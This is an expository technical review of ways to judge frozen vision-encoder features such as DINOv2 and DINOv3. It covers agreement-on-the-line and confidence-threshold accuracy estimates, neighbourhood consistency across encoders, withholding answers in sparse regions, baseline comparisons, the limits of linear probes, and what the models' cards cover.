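### Estimating accuracy without new labels

Two probes that were always right would always agree, so disagreement is a sign of error. *Agreement-on-the-line*, which Baek, Jiang and colleagues introduced in 2022 for networks trained from scratch, turns this into an estimate. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) extended it to probes on a frozen encoder. A user would proceed as follows:

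1. Train several probes on the same labelled images, each from a different random start, and stop them after different amounts of training.
2. For every pair of probes, measure how often they give the same answer on held-out familiar images, and how often on the unlabelled new ones.
3. Plot the second rate against the first and fit a line.
4. Use that line to convert each probe's accuracy on familiar images into an estimate for the new ones.

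The last step relies on an observed regularity. For many kinds of change, the accuracies of different models on new images lie on a line when plotted against their accuracies on familiar ones, and the agreement rates lie on nearly the same line:

$$\Phi^{-1}(r_{\text{new}}) = a\,\Phi^{-1}(r_{\text{familiar}}) + b$$

Here $r$ is either accuracy or agreement, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, which makes the relationship closer to linear. If the agreement rates give $a = 0.9$ and $b = -0.5$, a probe with 90% accuracy on familiar images should have about 74% on the new ones.

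The probes need different random starts. On damaged CIFAR-10 pictures, one variant of the method gave estimates that were off by an average of 14.6% of the true accuracy when the probes had different starts, and by 37.0% when they differed only in the order of their training images. Probes with the same start make the same mistakes on new images, so they agree too often and the estimate comes out too high. Standard software for logistic regression could cause the same problem, because a regularised linear probe has a single best solution, and probes that train until they reach it will agree on every image wherever they started.

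Using a confidence threshold takes less work because it needs only one probe. If the probe gets 10% of held-out familiar images wrong, the user finds the confidence level that 10% of all the held-out images fall below, then checks what percentage of the new images fall below it. If 24% do, the probe's estimated accuracy on the new images is 76%.

The 2024 study compared these estimates, using probes on an OpenCLIP encoder. The table gives the average error as a percentage of the true accuracy, so an error of 12% on a true accuracy of 50% is 6 percentage points. In the last column, the accuracy estimate is the probe's average confidence.

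| New images | Agreement line | Confidence threshold | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1, newly collected photographs | 2.0 | 2.6 | 4.9 |
| ImageNet-V2, newly collected photographs | 8.4 | 3.0 | 15.5 |
| Satellite images from other places and years | 7.3 | 12.2 | 19.9 |
| Product pictures of household objects | 11.8 | 84.2 | 63.1 |
| Wildlife cameras | 25.3 | 37.3 | 57.3 |
| ImageNet-C, Gaussian noise | 47.3 | 13.2 | 54.9 |
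| ImageNet-C, glass blur | 71.8 | 16.0 | 74.1 |

A user can sometimes tell without labels that the agreement method may be unreliable, because the agreement rates don't fit a line well. This happened in the last three rows, where $R^2$ was below 0.95. For the two kinds of image damage, switching to the confidence threshold would have helped a great deal. But a poor fit doesn't always mean a bad estimate. On tissue slides from other hospitals, $R^2$ was only 0.59, yet the estimate was off by only 6.4%.

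Neither method can detect an error that all the probes make confidently. If the encoder gives a rare tumour the same features as healthy tissue, every probe will classify the tumour as healthy, and the accuracy estimate will be too high. Adding probes on other encoders might expose such errors, but the probes could then stop falling on a single line, since vision encoders trained on different images can differ in robustness even when they are equally accurate on familiar images.

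Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, tested such estimates on 18 test sets, using conventional networks instead of frozen probes. Estimates from confidence thresholds were off by 8.5 percentage points on average, and those from average confidence by 12.3. Their method, FRAP, mixes the classifier's probabilities with CLIP's, measures how well the classifier agrees with the mixture, and applies a threshold to that agreement. It had the lowest average error, 6.5 points. When they replaced CLIP's answers with random ones, the error rose only to 8.1, so CLIP contributed fairly little. It would probably contribute even less in a field where it can't recognise the classes.

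### Do different encoders give an image the same neighbours?

These methods estimate accuracy for a whole collection of images. *Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation for Embedding Models* (Park, Julistiono and colleagues, 2023) instead tries to judge the features of a single image before anyone has chosen a task. It calls the features reliable if the best probes for many different tasks would, on average, do well on that image.

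Comparing the feature vectors from two encoders directly doesn't work. One encoder's feature space may be a rotated copy of the other's, in which case all the numbers differ but retrained probes would give identical answers. Park and colleagues therefore compare neighbours. They take a set of reference images, find the $k$ nearest to the new image $x$ in each encoder's feature space, and measure how much these sets overlap. With $M$ encoders and $A_i$ as the set from encoder $i$, the *neighbourhood consistency* is

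$$\text{NC}_k(x) = \frac{1}{M^2}\sum_{i<j} \frac{|A_i \cap A_j|}{|A_i \cup A_j|}$$

If two encoders each pick 100 neighbours for an image and 60 are the same, the shared fraction is 60 out of 140 distinct neighbours, or 0.43. If one encoder places a picture of a fox among dogs and the other places it among cats, the picture gets a low score. A distance-based detector would miss this disagreement if the picture were close to its neighbours in both encoders.

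Park and colleagues also prove a bound. Suppose some reference image $r$ lies within a distance $\epsilon$ of $x$ in every encoder's space, and moving by one unit in feature space changes a probe's output by at most $L$. Then the variance of the probes' predictions for $x$ is at most

$$(\sqrt{2}\,L\epsilon + \sigma_r)^2,$$

where $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation of their predictions for $r$. So if the encoders lead to similar predictions for a close common neighbour, they will do so for $x$ as well. The bound concerns consistency only, and the predictions could all be wrong in the same way.

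In experiments, neighbourhood consistency was a weak guide to accuracy. Park and colleagues trained sets of ten small ResNets and measured how well the score ranked images by the probes' accuracy on them. They used Kendall's $\tau$, which converts to the share of image pairs in the right order as $(1+\tau)/2$. Guessing gives a $\tau$ of 0, or 50% of pairs. When the encoder and the probes learned from the same collection, $\tau$ ranged from 0.17 to 0.37, or 59% to 68% of pairs. When the probes' images came from a different collection, $\tau$ ranged from 0.01 to 0.16, or 51% to 58% of pairs. Neighbourhood consistency never ranked images worse than chance, whereas distance to the nearest reference image sometimes did.

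Users with only one encoder can use a method from Park and colleagues, who add small random changes to the encoder's weights and compare the neighbours that the altered copies find. This worked about as well on new collections, with $\tau$ between 0.04 and 0.18. *Predicting Multi-View Rashomon Representation* (2026) tries to remove the need for altered copies by training a small network to predict, from one encoder's features, how much other encoders would agree.

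*Great Models Think Alike* (2023) found that an ImageNet classifier was more accurate on images for which its ranking of neighbours matched CLIP's. To try this comparison with DINOv3, a user should probably pair it with a different kind of encoder rather than with DINOv2. DINOv3's training images were selected partly with DINOv2, so the two models may share mistakes.

### Withholding answers in sparse regions

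Another approach is to answer only when the training data contains enough similar images. In *Prior Distribution and Model Confidence*, Kazanskii and Kasianov (2025) stored the DINOv2 features of ImageNet's training images. A separate classifier, trained on ImageNet with labels, labelled new images, but the system withheld the label unless the features of at least $N$ training images lay within a distance $L$ of the new image's features.

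The share of pictures that get an answer is the *coverage*, $c$. Lowering it should raise the accuracy $\text{acc}(c)$ of the remaining answers. If $A$ is the accuracy with nothing withheld, the *normalised gain* is

$$G = \frac{1}{0.9\,(1-A)}\int_{0.1}^{1} \big(\text{acc}(c) - A\big)\,dc$$

A gain of 0 means that withholding answers doesn't help, and a gain of 1 means that all the remaining answers are correct. Kazanskii and Kasianov chose $N$ using part of ImageNet-V2 and tested the method on the rest and on ObjectNet. These are the results for DeiT-B, a vision transformer. The last column can be calculated from the other two and is an average over coverage from 10% to 100%.

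| Test | Accuracy, nothing withheld | Normalised gain | Average accuracy of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 69.6% | 0.449 | about 83% |
| ObjectNet | 26.9% | 0.214 | about 43% |

Withholding answers helped on both tests, but most of the answers given on ObjectNet were still wrong. The gain on ObjectNet also varied a lot between groups of classes, with a standard deviation of 0.153.

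A score based on the same DINOv2 distances detected outside images with an AUROC of 58.7% on ImageNet-V2, barely better than guessing, and 85.1% on ObjectNet. So distance was more useful for finding errors on ImageNet-V2, even though it was worse at detecting outside images there. Kazanskii and Kasianov did not compare their method with the obvious alternative of withholding the answers with the lowest classifier confidence. Their classifiers also did not use DINOv2's features, so a probe on those features might benefit less from the method.

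### Is a simpler model just as good?

A score of 90% means little if a much simpler model also reaches 90%. In the rice-leaf study, ordinary convolutional networks scored 0.719 within a collection and 0.436 across collections, almost the same as DINOv2's 0.721 and 0.451. The DINOv2 features therefore did not prevent the drop across collections, which the study attributes to differences in how people took the photographs and in how common each disease was. Liu and colleagues likewise found that frozen DINOv3 performed only about as well on tissue slides as a generic ResNet-50.

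The user can compare the features with those from an older network pretrained on ImageNet and from a small encoder trained on the user's own images. Such an encoder beat the small DINO models on galaxy images. The user can also try a classifier given only each image's average colour. If it does well, the test may be measuring a difference between cameras.

The models should be compared on the same labelled images, counting the cases where only one of them is right. Suppose that on 200 images, only the DINOv2 probe is right 14 times and only the small network 6 times. DINOv2 is ahead by 4 points, with a 95% interval of

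$$\frac{14-6}{200} \pm \frac{1.96}{200}\sqrt{14+6-\frac{(14-6)^2}{200}} = 0.040 \pm 0.043$$

The two could therefore be equally good, and the user would need more labels to choose between them on accuracy.

### What a weak linear probe leaves open

A linear probe can do badly even when the features contain the information the task needs, because it can only draw flat boundaries. For example, if two features place healthy images at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and diseased ones at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), no straight line classifies more than three of the four groups correctly, but a nearest-neighbour classifier gets all four right.

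The user may also have chosen the wrong feature vector. *CANDOR* (2026) describes an experiment by Muthyala and colleagues, who inserted small changes into chest X-rays and trained classifiers on frozen features. The classifiers did no better than chance with the class token, but they detected both the changes and small lesions when given only the patch features from the affected region. Averaging all the patches might not have helped, since a lesion that fills 2 of 256 patches contributes less than 1% of the average.

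The choice of classifier can affect the score even with the same encoder. *DINO-MX* (2025) reports that the small DINOv2 scored 0.86 with a linear probe and 0.96 with nearest neighbours on OrganAMNIST, a set of small CT images of organs. The project apparently retrained the encoder first, so the gap may differ without retraining.

Before giving up on an encoder, a user can try a nearest-neighbour classifier, a small nonlinear classifier, and the patch features from the relevant region. If all of these fail but retraining the encoder on the same labels works, the frozen features probably either lack the distinction the task needs or contain it in a form that would take many more labels to extract, a difference that matters little to the user.

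*Adaptation of Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis* (2025), a survey, warns that good linear-probe results on carefully prepared benchmarks may overstate how robust frozen features are in a clinic.

### What the model cards cover

A model card is a short document that describes a model's intended uses and known limits. The limits listed for DINOv2 depend on where the user downloads it. Meta's *Model Card for DINOv2-S/B/L/g* warns of "significant biases" toward rich households in Western countries, and Microsoft's *Facebook DinoV2 Image Embeddings ViT Base* repeats the warning. The model-sharing site Hugging Face has a different card, *Vision Transformer (large-sized model) trained using DINOv2*, which its staff say they wrote because the DINOv2 team had not written one. Its section on intended uses and limitations suggests extracting features but lists no limitations.

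The DINOv3 model card, copied in *dinov3 vitl16 pretrain lvd1689m*, has a longer list of uses, including classification, image retrieval, depth estimation, segmentation and tracking objects in video. Its section on risks covers lower accuracy for low-income households and a performance gap between Europe and Africa, but not medical scans or other specialised images. Yet Meta expected DINOv3 to help in fields including healthcare and autonomous vehicles.

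The dataset documentation doesn't fill this gap, because it describes the training images and not how well the features work on a particular task.

Both cards also recommend retraining the encoder only as a last step. This is sensible for ordinary photographs, but on chest X-rays a small retrained network did better than the largest frozen DINOv3 model.
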